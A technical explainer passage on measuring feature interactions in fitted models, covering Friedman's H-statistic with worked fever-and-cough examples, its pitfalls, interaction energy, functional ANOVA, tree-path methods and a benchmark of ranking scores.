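With eight times as many rows, direct averaging took 63 times as long and FastPD took roughly eight times as long. The programs were written in different languages, so these growth rates are more informative than small differences in running time.

Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on real data. They fitted XGBoost models to 96 datasets and scored each main effect and interaction by its average absolute size. The path-dependent shortcut was off by more than 30% on at least one of the leading effects or interactions in 33 datasets. FastPD had errors that large in 18 datasets with only 50 background rows, and in nine with 100. They suggest increasing the background sample, for example from 100 rows to 200, and checking that the curves barely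 change.

Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) compute exact curves even faster in *WOODELF++*. Their method puts the points for all the variables into one small artificial table. For example, three rows are enough to plot age at 30, 50 and 90 and blood pressure at 80, 100 and 150, because each row holds one value of each variable. A single run of their earlier SHAP algorithm, modified to fix one variable at a time, then returns both curves. On 400,000 rows, the method was up to six times as fast as FastPD for functions of one or two variables, and up to 100,000 times as fast as scikit-learn, which averages predictions directly.

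A tree ensemble's predictions change only at its split points, so its partial dependence curve is a series of steps. Wettenstein and colleagues use the split points to choose which values to calculate, so the plot is exact for every possible value of the variable. The methods differ most in speed when calculating interactions among groups of variables of every size. WOODELF++ calculated all of them for the 400,000 rows in five minutes, while FastPD was estimated to need more than a million years, because its running time doubles with each extra variable in a tree.

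## What does Friedman's H-statistic calculate?

The H-statistic measures how far a fitted model's centred partial dependence functions depart from additivity, as a share of variance. Friedman and Popescu define one version for a pair of variables, one for a single variable against all the others, and one for a group of three.

### The three statistics

The statistic for a pair of variables $j$ and $k$ starts from a residual, the part of their joint effect that the two separate curves miss. For row $i$ it is

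$$r_i = \hat F_{jk} - \hat F_j - \hat F_k,$$

with each function evaluated at that row's own values. Over a dataset of $N$ rows, the pair statistic is

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat F_{jk}^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of squared residuals, and the denominator is the sum of squares of the joint function, which includes the main effects. Because the functions average zero over the data, each sum of squares is $N$ times a variance. $H_{jk}^2$ is therefore the share of the joint function's variance that the two curves leave unexplained. It is 0 if the joint function is additive and 1 if both curves are flat, as with the two coins.

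Centring also means that adding a constant to every prediction does not change the result. The sums run over the rows of the data, whereas a partial dependence plot uses a grid of chosen values. A combination of feature values that occurs in many rows therefore counts for more than a rare one.

To test one variable against all the others, Friedman and Popescu use $\hat F_{\setminus j}$, the partial dependence on every variable except $j$. You get it for a row by keeping the row's other values, setting $j$ to each value in the data in turn, and averaging. If $j$ interacts with nothing, the centred prediction is the sum of this function and the curve for $j$, so the statistic is

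$$H_j^2 = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[F(x_i) - \hat F_j(x_{ij}) - \hat F_{\setminus j}(x_{i\setminus j})\big]^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}F^2(x_i)}$$

This is the share of the predictions' variance that comes from interactions between $j$ and any number of other variables. The denominator is the same for every variable.

The statistic for three variables picks out what remains after all the main effects and pair interactions among them:

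$$H_{jkl}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\hat F_{jkl} - \hat F_{jk} - \hat F_{jl} - \hat F_{kl} + \hat F_j + \hat F_k + \hat F_l\big]^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat F_{jkl}^2}$$

The formula evaluates every function at the feature values in row $i$. Subtracting the three pair functions removes each main effect twice, so the formula adds each one back once.

### A calculation by hand

Model A has only two variables and an average prediction of 20, so its centred joint function is just the prediction minus 20.

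| Fever | Cough | Prediction | Centred | Fever curve | Cough curve | Sum of curves | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −40 | 20 |
| no | yes | 0 | −20 | −20 | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| yes | no | 0 | −20 | 20 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| yes | yes | 80 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

The squared residuals add up to 4 × 400 = 1600. The squared centred predictions add up to 400 + 400 + 400 + 3600 = 4800. So $H^2$ is 1600/4800, or about 0.33.

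Model B adds 10 points for every patient with a cough, which raises the average prediction to 25.

| Fever | Cough | Prediction | Centred | Fever curve | Cough curve | Sum of curves | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | −25 | −20 | −25 | −45 | 20 |
| no | yes | 10 | −15 | −20 | 25 | 5 | −20 |
| yes | no | 0 | −25 | 20 | −25 | −5 | −20 |
| yes | yes | 90 | 65 | 20 | 25 | 45 | 20 |

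The residuals are the same as before, but the squared centred predictions now add up to 625 + 225 + 625 + 4225 = 5700. $H^2$ falls to 1600/5700, or about 0.28, because the main effect of cough has grown.

Some programs and papers report $H$, the square root of $H^2$, which is 0.58 for Model A and 0.53 for Model B. Taking the square root makes small values look larger, since an $H$ of 0.2 is 4% of the variance. Ridgeway's manual page for the R boosting package gbm, *Estimate the strength of interaction effects*, gives a formula that helps with interpreting $H$. If the model is $\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_3 x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then $H = |\beta_3| / \sqrt{\beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2 + \beta_3^2}$. (The manual writes the last term of the model as $\beta_3 x_3$, but the result holds for the product.)

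If you code each symptom as 1 when present and −1 when absent, Model A has coefficients of 20 for each symptom and 20 for their interaction, so $H = 20/\sqrt{1200} = 0.58$. Model B has coefficients of 20 and 25 for the symptoms and 20 for their interaction, so $H = 20/\sqrt{1425} = 0.53$.

In a model with two variables, the statistic for fever against everything else is the same as the pair statistic, because cough is the only other variable. With a third variable, the two statistics can differ. In the earlier example, a tree predicts 80 only for patients with all three of its symptoms. The variance of its predictions is 700, with 100 from each of the three main effects, 100 from each of the three pair interactions, and 100 from the three-way interaction.

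- One symptom against the others takes in two pair interactions and the three-way one, so $H_j^2$ = 300/700, or 0.43.
- For two symptoms, averaging over the third leaves a function that is 40 when both are present and 0 otherwise. This is Model A at half size, so $H_{jk}^2$ is again 0.33.
- For all three symptoms, $H_{jkl}^2$ = 100/700, or 0.14.

The three numbers have different denominators, so you can't add them up or subtract one from another.

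### Finding interactions in data with a known formula

Friedman and Popescu tested the statistics on data they had generated themselves, so they knew the right answer. The dataset had 5,000 rows and 100 variables. Each variable took one of ten values, 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9, at random. Only eight of them affected the outcome, through the function

$$F^*(x) = 9\prod_{j=1}^{3} e^{-3(1-x_j)^2} - 0.8\,e^{-2(x_4 - x_5)} + 2\sin^2(\pi x_6) - 2.5(x_7 - x_8)$$

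Friedman and Popescu added random noise with half the standard deviation of the function. The function's first term is large only when $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are all high, so those three interact. $x_4$ and $x_5$ interact with each other, while $x_6$, $x_7$ and $x_8$ have only main effects. They chose the coefficients so that all eight variables would have about the same overall influence.

The fitted model was a weighted sum of 351 rules and linear terms. Its average error in estimating the true function was 0.18, on a scale where always guessing the median gives an error of 1. The error was 0.43 for a version restricted to main effects and 0.58 for a purely linear one, so the full model had learned a good deal about the interactions. One of its most important rules added 0.79 to the prediction when $x_1$ was at least 0.35 and $x_2$ and $x_3$ were at least 0.45, which is true of 15% of the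 rows.

They then used the three statistics in sequence and, at each stage, plotted how far $H$ exceeded its average across ten models refitted to data without interactions.

1. They calculated $H_j$ for the first ten variables. $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ had high values, $x_4$ and $x_5$ had somewhat lower ones, and there was no evidence of interactions for $x_6$ to $x_{10}$.
2. They calculated $H_{jk}$ for $x_1$ with each of the other nine. Only $x_2$ and $x_3$ stood out. The same calculation for $x_4$ found only $x_5$, and for $x_5$ only $x_4$.
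3. Since $x_1$ had two partners, they needed to know whether it interacted with each one separately or with both jointly. They calculated $H_{12l}$ for $x_1$ and $x_2$ with each remaining variable, and only $x_3$ stood out.

The sequence identified the three-way interaction and the two-way interaction in the formula, and no others. Because the formula is known, you can also calculate the values a perfect model would have.

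| Statistic | Variables | $H^2$ | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One against the rest | $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$ | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| One against the rest | $x_4$ or $x_5$ | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Pair | any two of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Pair | $x_4$ and $x_5$ | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Triple | $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | 0.05 | 0.23 |

These interactions are strong by design, but the three-way statistic is only 0.05. The first term of the formula is a product of three rising curves, and main effects and pair interactions account for most of the variation in such a product.

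That also made the search easier, because the three-variable interaction showed up in the pair statistics. In the earlier model that multiplies three variables equal to 1 or −1, every $H_j^2$ is 1, but every pair statistic is 0/0. Someone who looked for triples only among variables with strong pair interactions would never test the right one. A high $H_j$ with no high pair statistic for the same variable is a sign that this may have happened. Friedman and Popescu also point out that real data seldom divide as neatly as their simulation, because variables tend to have many interactions of varying strength.

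### Boston house values

The real-data example used a public dataset on 506 neighbourhoods in the Boston area, with 13 variables for predicting the median house value. The full model had an error of 0.33, against 0.37 for a model with only main effects and 0.49 for a linear model, so the evidence for interactions was weaker than in the simulation.

The single-variable statistics suggested that five variables were involved in interactions: air pollution, number of rooms, distance to employment centres, the pupil–teacher ratio, and the percentage of "lower status" residents (the dataset's own term). Friedman and Popescu examined two of these further and found that the number of rooms interacted with pollution and the pupil–teacher ratio, while the percentage of lower-status residents interacted with pollution and distance. Because each of the two interacted with more than one variable, they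 also tested for three-way interactions and found none.

$H$ gives only the size of an interaction, so the next step was to plot the two-variable partial dependence functions. One plot showed predicted house values rising sharply where the distance to employment centres and the percentage of lower-status residents were both very small. The model's strongest rule covers much the same places, adding about $10,100 to the predicted value for neighbourhoods very close to employment centres with few lower-status residents and a high pupil–teacher ratio. Only five of the 506 neighbourhoods meet these conditions, two in Back Bay and three on Beacon Hill, so this interaction may depend on only a few rows.

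### A motor insurance model

Insurers care about interactions because their price tables usually combine main effects, with an extra term for each interaction they know about. In *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods*, Henckaerts, Côté and colleagues (2019) fitted boosted trees to data on 163,212 policyholders of a Belgian motor insurer. For their model of how often policyholders claim, they published the 15 highest pair statistics, from 0.2687 down to 0.0678. These are the top seven.

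| Pair | H-statistic |
|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.2687 |
| Fuel type and vehicle power | 0.1666 |
| Vehicle age and vehicle power | 0.1319 |
| Policyholder's age and sex | 0.1293 |
| Coverage type and longitude | 0.1203 |
| Vehicle age and coverage type | 0.1185 |
| Policyholder's age and vehicle power | 0.1062 |

Latitude and longitude rank first because both are needed to locate where someone lives. The interaction between the policyholder's age and the vehicle's power ranks only seventh, although insurers already knew it well and the standard pricing model in the same study included it. Grouped partial dependence plots showed that claims rose most steeply with power among the youngest drivers. In the plots for age and sex, predicted risk was higher for men than for women at ages 18 to 33, and higher for women in the older groups.

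Henckaerts and colleagues define $H^2$ in their text but label the table column "H-statistic". They built the model with gbm, whose own function for the statistic returns $H$. The interaction between latitude and longitude accounts for about 7% of the variance of their joint effect if the table lists $H$, and 27% if it lists $H^2$.

In five of the six models of claim size, tuning resulted in trees with a single split, which cannot contain interactions, so there were none for the H-statistic to measure.

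### How large is large?

No agreed threshold separates a strong interaction from a weak one. Herbinger and colleagues note that it is unclear which values count as high or low even though the statistic is standardised, and *Feature Interaction* lists this as a limitation. Users therefore set their own limits. *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) describes a small neural network that predicts how much sunlight snow reflects. The $H$ values for its six pairs of variables ran from 0.04 to 0.18. The paper treats values below 0.2 as weak because their squares are under 5%, which it describes as a share of the variance of the prediction. However, $H_{jk}^2$ is a share of the variance of the pair's joint effect, which may itself be a small or large part of the prediction.

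The same function can also have different values of $H^2$ on different data. If 60% of patients had a fever and 60% a cough, independently, Model A's $H^2$ would be 0.25 instead of 0.33. At 40% each, it would be 0.43. Values from two hospitals' patients are therefore not directly comparable, even if both hospitals use the same model.

### Cost and sampling

Partial dependence is an average over $n$ rows, and the H-statistic uses its value at $n$ points, so each partial dependence function takes up to $n^2$ predictions. Calculating the H-statistic for a pair of variables takes three functions, or $3n^2$ predictions. Measuring one variable's interaction with all the others takes two functions, or $2n^2$. (*Feature Interaction* gives these two counts the other way round.) With 5,000 rows, one pair takes up to 75 million predictions. With 100 variables there are 4,950 pairs, which take about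 126 billion predictions even if you calculate each one-variable function only once.

You can reduce this computation in several ways. If a variable has few distinct values, you can evaluate each distinct point once and weight it by the number of rows that share it, as gbm does. For tree ensembles, the FastPD algorithm of Liu and colleagues avoids the repeated predictions. You can also calculate $H_j$ first, as in the 2008 paper, and then calculate the pairwise statistics only for variables with a high $H_j$.

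The most common shortcut is to use fewer rows. The R package hstats samples 500 by default, which reduces the number of predictions needed for a pair from 75 million to 750,000. Its documentation, *hstats*, warns that the resulting estimates are typically not very robust. For a model as simple as Model A, the error is small. In a random sample of 500 patients, the share with each symptom is typically about two percentage points away from 50%. If both shares were 52%, $H^2$ would be 0.32, and if both were 48%, it would be 0.35. The estimate is less reliable when an interaction depends on rare rows. If the interaction concerns 1% of the data, as the strongest Boston rule does, a sample of 500 contains about five of the relevant rows, and perhaps only two or three. *Feature Interaction* recommends repeating the calculation a few times to see whether the values are stable.

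### Values above 1

$H^2$ can exceed 1, although a share of variance should not. *REPID* (2022) points out that the numerator and denominator of $H^2$ both depend on how the two variables occur together in the data. The one-variable curves in the numerator also average over combinations that never occur.

For example, suppose a model predicts a risk of 0 for patients with neither fever nor cough, 10 for fever only, 10 for cough only, and 80 for both. You calculate $H^2$ at a clinic where patients are split equally among the first three groups and nobody has both symptoms. Their predictions are all 0 or 10, with an average of 20/3, so the joint function varies little. The curves for fever and cough vary a lot, because their averages include the prediction of 80 for patients with both symptoms, even though this clinic has no such patients.

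| Patients | Prediction | Centred | Sum of curves | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −6.67 | −20 | 13.33 |
| Fever only | 10 | 3.33 | 10 | −6.67 |
| Cough only | 10 | 3.33 | 10 | −6.67 |

The squared residuals sum to 266.7 and the squared centred predictions sum to 66.7, so $H^2$ is 4. An additive model would give these patients exactly the same predictions. The interaction comes entirely from the value of 80, which applies to none of them.

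The calculation has negligible rounding error. Ridgeway's manual page nevertheless says that values of $H$ above 1 "are not possible" and attributes them to rounding when the main effects are weak. gbm's source code (Ridgeway, *R/interact.gbm.R*) therefore replaces any such value with NaN, the code for an undefined number. The documentation for the machine-learning platform H2O (*FriedmanPopescusH*) gives the same explanation for its own NaN results. Rounding can be the cause, such as when the model barely uses either variable and the ratio is close to 0/0. But NaN can also mean that the model is extrapolating, in which case the user loses a useful warning.

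### What current software reports

hstats lets you see such values, and its documentation attributes them to extrapolation. Mayer (2025), in *hstats*, released version 1.2.2 in October 2025. The package works with any model that returns predictions, including those with several outputs. According to R Documentation's *hstats* page, it calculates $H_j^2$ for every variable and then pair statistics for the five variables with the highest values, which makes ten pairs. It calculates three-way statistics only on request. For survival forests, which predict risk at a series of times, it can use either the cumulative risk or the probability of survival. Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, set out how to adapt the statistic to such models in general.

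hstats reports $H^2$ by default, while gbm reports $H$, so the same interaction can appear as 0.09 in hstats and 0.30 in gbm. gbm also passes its partial dependence routine only the stored trees and the values of the chosen variables, not the other columns of the data, so it cannot average over actual rows. It uses the faster path-dependent method instead, which is unreliable when variables are correlated.

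hstats also adds a statistic for the whole model, the share of the variance of the predictions that all the main effects together leave unexplained:

$$H^2 = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F(x_i) - \sum_{j}\hat F_j(x_{ij})\big]^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}F^2(x_i)}$$

For the tree with three symptoms, this is 400/700, or 0.57. In the package's own example, an XGBoost model of the logarithm of about 14,000 house prices in Miami-Dade County, it was 0.10. The main interaction in that model was between a house's age and its distance from the ocean, with age mattering less near the water. All these figures depend on the scale of the prediction. Another model in the manual has effects that add up on the logarithmic scale, so its H-statistics are zero on that scale, but on the original scale every pair of variables interacts.

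hstats can also leave out the denominator and report the square root of the mean squared residual, which is in the same units as the prediction. For fever and cough, it is 20 points in both Model A and Model B. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) ranks pairs by the square of this quantity, the interaction energy, which is 400 in both models.

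## Which interaction scores put the strongest pairs first?

The 50 variables in a tree ensemble form 1,225 pairs, so analysts usually sort the pairs by a score and examine the top of the list. The pair version of H² ranks pairs poorly because it divides by the variance of the pair's own joint function. Strong main effects therefore lower the score, and two variables that the model hardly uses can score 1.

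### When H² reverses the order

If Model B added 100 points for a cough instead of 10, the interaction energy would still be 400. But the variance of cough's main effect would rise from 625 to 4,900, and H² would fall from 0.28 to 0.07.

Gao and Sun worked out exactly when this effect reverses the order of two pairs. Let $\Delta$ be a pair's interaction energy and $M$ the combined variance of its two centred curves. They calculate both on a grid of values of the two variables, and weight each cell by the product of its row's weight and its column's weight. On such a grid, the residuals average zero along every row and every column, so they are uncorrelated with any function of one variable. The variance of the joint function is therefore exactly $M + \Delta$, and

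$$H^2 = \frac{\Delta}{M + \Delta} = \frac{1}{1 + M/\Delta}$$

Now take two interacting pairs, $u$ and $v$, where $u$ has the higher energy. Because H² falls as $M/\Delta$ rises, H² puts $v$ above $u$ if and only if

$$\frac{M_u}{\Delta_u} > \frac{M_v}{\Delta_v}$$

If every pair had the same $M$, H² and energy would give the same order. Reversals happen because main effects differ in size.

The formula also holds for the usual version of H², which sums over the rows of the data, if the two variables are independent. If they are correlated, the variances may not add up, which is how H² reached 4 in the clinic where nobody had both symptoms. The exact condition then no longer applies, but each pair still has its own denominator.

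Gao and Sun's example shows how far the order can go wrong. Four independent variables are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the true relationship is $10x_1 + x_1x_2$. The fitted model is almost perfect, except that it has picked up a tiny false interaction:

$$F(x) = 10x_1 + x_1x_2 + \varepsilon x_3x_4$$

| Pair | Joint function | $M$ | $\Delta$ | H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $10x_1 + x_1x_2$ | 100 | 1 | 1/101 |
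| $x_3$ and $x_4$ | $\varepsilon x_3x_4$ | 0 | $\varepsilon^2$ | 1 |
| $x_1$ with $x_3$ or $x_4$ | $10x_1$ | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ with $x_3$ or $x_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the false interaction moves a prediction by only a thousandth of a point, and its energy is a millionth of the true pair's. Its H² is still 1, the highest possible score, while the true pair's is about 0.01. Making the model more accurate doesn't help. Multiplying a joint function by a constant leaves H² unchanged, so the false pair's H² stays at 1 for any $\varepsilon$ above zero.

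A false interaction's energy shrinks as the interaction does, so ranking by energy eventually puts the pairs in the right order. Gao and Sun prove a general version of this. Let $d$ be the size of the weakest true interaction, measured as the square root of its energy, and let $e$ be the largest error in any pair's estimated joint function, measured in the same way. Subtracting the main effects cannot make an error larger, so a pair with no interaction has a measured size of at most $e$, and an interacting pair has one of at least $d - e$. If $e$ is less than half of $d$, every interacting pair ranks above every non-interacting pair.

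The guarantee covers only interactions that appear in the two-variable partial dependence function, so ranking by energy would still miss every pair in the earlier model that multiplies three variables.

The idea of energy was not new, since Friedman and Popescu had already offered a different denominator for ranking interactions by influence, and Inglis, Parnell and Hurley dropped the denominator in 2022. Dividing every pair's energy by the same number, such as the variance of the predictions, keeps the order unchanged and makes the scores easier to read.

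H² is still the better measure if you want to know whether two separate curves describe a pair well enough. In the example, the curve for $x_1$ alone accounts for 99% of the variance of the joint function, so H² is correctly low. But an interaction that makes up a small share of a large joint effect can matter more to the predictions than one that makes up all of a negligible joint effect.

The grid also fixes the number of predictions in advance. With 12 values per variable, as in Gao and Sun's experiments, each pair has 144 cells. Averaging each cell over 3,000 rows takes 432,000 predictions per pair, or about 530 million for all 1,225 pairs.

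### Irrelevant variables at the top of the list

Greenwell and colleagues ran into this problem in 2018. They simulated data from a standard test function with ten independent variables, each uniform between 0 and 1:

$$Y = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3 - 0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5 + \text{noise}$$

In the formula, only $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact, and $x_6$ to $x_{10}$ do not appear. $H$ was calculated for every pair from boosted trees fitted with gbm, with settings chosen by cross-validation. The two highest scores went to $x_8$ with $x_9$ and $x_7$ with $x_{10}$.

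They proposed a different score, based on the idea that if two variables interact, the importance of one depends on the value of the other. Take the two-variable partial dependence function and hold $x_k$ at one value. The spread of the predictions as $x_j$ varies, $s_j(x_k)$, measures how much $x_j$ matters there. If the spread changes a lot from one value of $x_k$ to the next, the variables interact. The score applies this in both directions and takes the average:

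$$I_{jk} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\text{SD}_{x_k}\big(s_j(x_k)\big) + \text{SD}_{x_j}\big(s_k(x_j)\big)\Big]$$

For yes-or-no variables, the spread is the range divided by four, as in their importance score. In Model A, fever's spread is 0 among patients without a cough and 20 among patients with one. The standard deviation of those two numbers is about 14, and doing the same calculation for cough gives the same result. In Model B, cough's spread is 2.5 without fever and 22.5 with it. These numbers also differ by 20, so the score is again about 14. The extra 10 points for cough don't change the score, just as they don't change energy.

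On the simulated data, it ranked the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ clearly first for both the boosted trees and a neural network. The test used one function and one dataset of 500 rows, so it shows that $H$ can fail but not how often.

The new score can also miss interactions that reverse an effect, although it detects those that strengthen or weaken one, because standard deviations have no sign. In a model of the two coins, changing the first coin moves the prediction by 1 whichever way the second one landed, but the direction reverses. The spread is therefore constant, and the score is zero even though the model consists entirely of an interaction. Energy does detect the interaction between the coins.

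### Functional ANOVA

A more systematic approach than energy divides the model into main effects and interactions, then scores each pair by the variance of its interaction term. But a model can be divided in many ways. You could add a function of fever to an interaction that involves fever and subtract it from fever's main effect without changing the predictions.

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), also known as the Hoeffding decomposition, settles this by requiring each piece to average zero when you hold any smaller group of its variables fixed. An interaction between fever and cough, for example, must average zero among patients with fever, patients without fever, patients with cough, and patients without cough. Such a piece contains nothing that a main effect could explain. Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948 for independent variables. When the variables are independent,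 a pair's piece is its joint function minus the two curves, and the variance of that piece is the interaction energy, which is 400 for Models A and B.

Charles Stone in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007 extended the decomposition to correlated variables. The fever data in which 80% of patients with fever also have a cough show the effect. Model A's average prediction is 32, and the rule gives these pieces:

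| Patient | Fever's main effect | Cough's main effect | Interaction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 20 | 20 | 8 | 80 |
| Fever only | 20 | −20 | −32 | 0 |
| Cough only | −20 | 20 | −32 | 0 |
| Neither | −20 | −20 | 8 | 0 |

Among patients with fever, the interaction averages 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 32 = 0, as the rule requires. Its variance is 256, compared with 400 when the symptoms are independent, so rankings by this measure depend on the data as well as the model.

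With two yes-or-no variables, you can find the pieces by solving a few equations. For a large model with correlated variables, nobody had a practical way to estimate them without knowing the distribution of the data. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, solved this for tree ensembles by handling one tree at a time:

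1. For each variable, collect all the values at which the tree splits on it. They divide the variable's range into intervals, and the intervals of two variables together form a grid of cells.
2. Give each main effect one unknown number per interval and each pair one unknown number per cell.
3. Choose the numbers by least squares. The pieces should add up to the tree's prediction for each row of a data sample, and each piece should average zero as the rule requires.
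4. Add up the pieces from all the trees.

By default, TreeHFD goes no further than interactions between pairs of variables. If a pair's cell contains no rows, the cell takes its value from a neighbouring one. The running time grows in proportion to the number of rows but exponentially with tree depth, so TreeHFD suits boosted trees better than random forests. For forests, the user can set it to ignore the deepest splits.

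Bénard proves that the estimates converge to the exact pieces as the data sample grows. He also tested them on a function with a known decomposition, $\sin(2\pi x_1) + x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, using six variables with pairwise correlations of 0.5. The model was an XGBoost ensemble of 100 trees fitted to 5,000 rows. For the two interacting pairs, TreeHFD's mean squared error was 0.04, while the SHAP interaction values from TreeSHAP had errors of 0.35 and 0.27.

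TreeSHAP is not designed to estimate this decomposition, so it was bound to do worse. More surprisingly, its values were even further from the two decompositions that define SHAP interaction values, with errors of 0.77 and 0.82 for marginal averaging and 0.68 and 0.60 for conditional averaging.

For ranking, the more useful evidence is how well each method keeps main effects out of the interactions. Bénard measured the correlation between each interaction and the main effects of its two variables, and took the largest value in each dataset. On the seven real datasets with results for both methods, this value was at most 0.07 for TreeHFD and between 0.13 and 0.85 for TreeSHAP. A high value means that part of a main effect has ended up in the interaction, which could rank a pair too high. Bénard's tests compare the components but do not check which pairs come first.

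### Variables that share tree paths

Other scores use the structure of the trees and require no predictions. Variables can interact within a single tree only if the tree splits on them along the same path, so variables that often share a path are candidates for interaction.

Iterative random forests, which Basu and colleagues introduced in 2018, search for groups of variables that keep appearing on the same paths. The method trains a forest, then trains another in which variables with high gain are more likely to be available at each split, and repeats this several times to make the paths more stable. It then searches the last forest for these groups. *Learning epistatic polygenic phenotypes with Boolean interactions*, which applies the method to genetic data, notes that the computation needed for the search does not grow exponentially with the size of the group, so the method can find interactions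 among more than two variables. Because the method favours variables with high gain, it may also share gain's bias towards variables with many possible splits.

Sharing a path is weak evidence of an interaction by itself, because a deep tree will also split on two variables that have large main effects and no interaction. In *Provable Boolean interaction recovery from tree ensemble obtained via random forests*, Behr, Wang and colleagues (2022) distinguish interactions from separate main effects with a measure they call depth-weighted prevalence. A random path starts at the top of a randomly chosen tree and goes left or right at each split with equal probability. The prevalence of a combination such as "fever and no cough" is the probability that the path splits on both variables and goes in those directions. Only a variable's first split on the path counts, and only if its gain exceeds a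 small threshold.

The first split on each variable goes in the required direction half the time, so the prevalence of a combination of $s$ variables is at most $2^{-s}$. Multiplying by $2^s$ gives a score with a maximum of 1. For Model A, suppose half the trees split on fever first and the other half on cough first.

| Combination | Prevalence, fever first | Prevalence, cough first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
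| Fever and cough | ¼ | ¼ | 1 |
| Fever and no cough | ¼ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cough and no fever | 0 | ¼ | 0.5 |
| Neither symptom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fever, whatever the cough | ½ | ¼ | 0.75 |

The zeros arise because, among patients who lack one symptom, splitting on the other gains nothing. Only the true combination reaches 1, and only because the trees differ. If every tree split on fever first, "fever and no cough" would also score 1. Behr and colleagues conclude that the random choice of variables at each split is essential. With too few variables to choose from, the splits hardly depend on the outcome, and with too many, the trees are nearly identical.

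They prove that, as the number of rows grows, the method recovers exactly the right combinations. The proof assumes that the outcome is a sum of threshold rules like Model A's, the variables are independent, and no variable belongs to more than one rule. Vuk and colleagues extend the result to single predictions by also requiring the combination to appear on most of the paths followed by the row being predicted.

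Model B breaks the last assumption because cough appears both in the rule for fever and cough and in a rule of its own. If the threshold is low enough to count the 10-point effect, every path has a split on cough that counts, so cough alone scores 1, and so does "fever and cough". The method has to discard any combination that contains a smaller one with a top score, since otherwise it would report every pair of main effects as an interaction. It would therefore report cough and miss the interaction.

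Overlapping rules can also make the question ambiguous. Suppose the outcome is 1 when two coins match. You can describe it as one rule for two heads plus another for two tails, or as 1 minus a rule for each of the two mismatches. The descriptions use different combinations but make identical predictions, so no method could identify the true one.

Vuk and colleagues simulated data with 20 variables and one or two rules of two to four variables each. When the ranking from the whole forest was already fairly accurate, adding a row's own paths improved it. But for rules with four variables, adding them could make the ranking worse, because few training rows follow a path that long.

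### Finding pairs for an additive model

FAST, which Lou, Caruana and colleagues published in 2013, scores pairs for a different purpose. It chooses which interactions to add to a model that is additive apart from a limited number of pairs:

$$g(\hat y) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k) \in P} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $P$ is the set of chosen pairs, and $g$ converts the prediction to the scale on which the effects add up, such as log-odds. These models are called GA²Ms, for generalized additive models with pairwise interactions. You can plot every term, so the model is readable if $P$ is small. *BAM* (2026) names the explainable boosting machine (EBM) as a modern implementation. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) traces the FAST measure to the work that introduced the models.

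*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes FAST as a greedy search that fits the main effects first, then adds pairs one at a time, choosing the pair that most reduces the remaining error. On Model A's patients, the mean squared error is 400 with main effects alone, and adding a term for fever and cough reduces it to zero. The error drops by the same amount on Model B's patients. When the variables are independent and there is no noise, this drop equals the interaction energy.

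Unlike the other scores, FAST measures improvement in fit to the actual outcomes and doesn't need a fitted ensemble. It can find an interaction that an ensemble has missed, but its scores don't describe what any particular ensemble does.

FAST depends on how well the main effects fit. If a variable's fitted curve is slightly wrong, any pair that contains the variable can reduce the error by correcting the curve. Gao and Sun found that 83% of the false pairs FAST selected in their tests contained one variable with a main effect, and they attribute the selections to this leftover curvature. FAST can also miss real interactions. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) compared several models of this kind on simulated data, and GAMI-Net, a neural network version, did well except when its FAST filter missed some of the true pairs. In the same study, alternating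 between fitting main effects and fitting interactions improved another of the models, especially when variables were correlated, which is consistent with errors in one stage affecting the other.

### Twelve functions with known interactions

Gao and Sun compared ten methods on twelve functions with known interactions. One was the function that Greenwell and colleagues used, one was a smooth function, and the other ten, F1 to F10, came from other researchers' work on detecting interactions. For each function, they generated 10,000 rows and repeated the experiment with 32 random seeds.

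Their main measure was recall in the top 15, the share of the true pairs that a method places among its 15 highest scores. They also reported average precision, which scores the whole ranking and gives more credit for true pairs near the top. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

| Score | Model | Recall in top 15 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction energy | XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.90 |
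| TreeSHAP interaction values | XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| H² | XGBoost | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Interaction energy | Neural network | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | Neural network | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| NID | Neural network | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | Reference code | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Archipelago | Reference code | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| SHAP-IQ | Reference code | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Faith-Shap | Reference code | 0.56 | 0.49 |
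| H², from the hstats package | Reference code | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Iterative random forests | Reference code | 0.44 | 0.22 |

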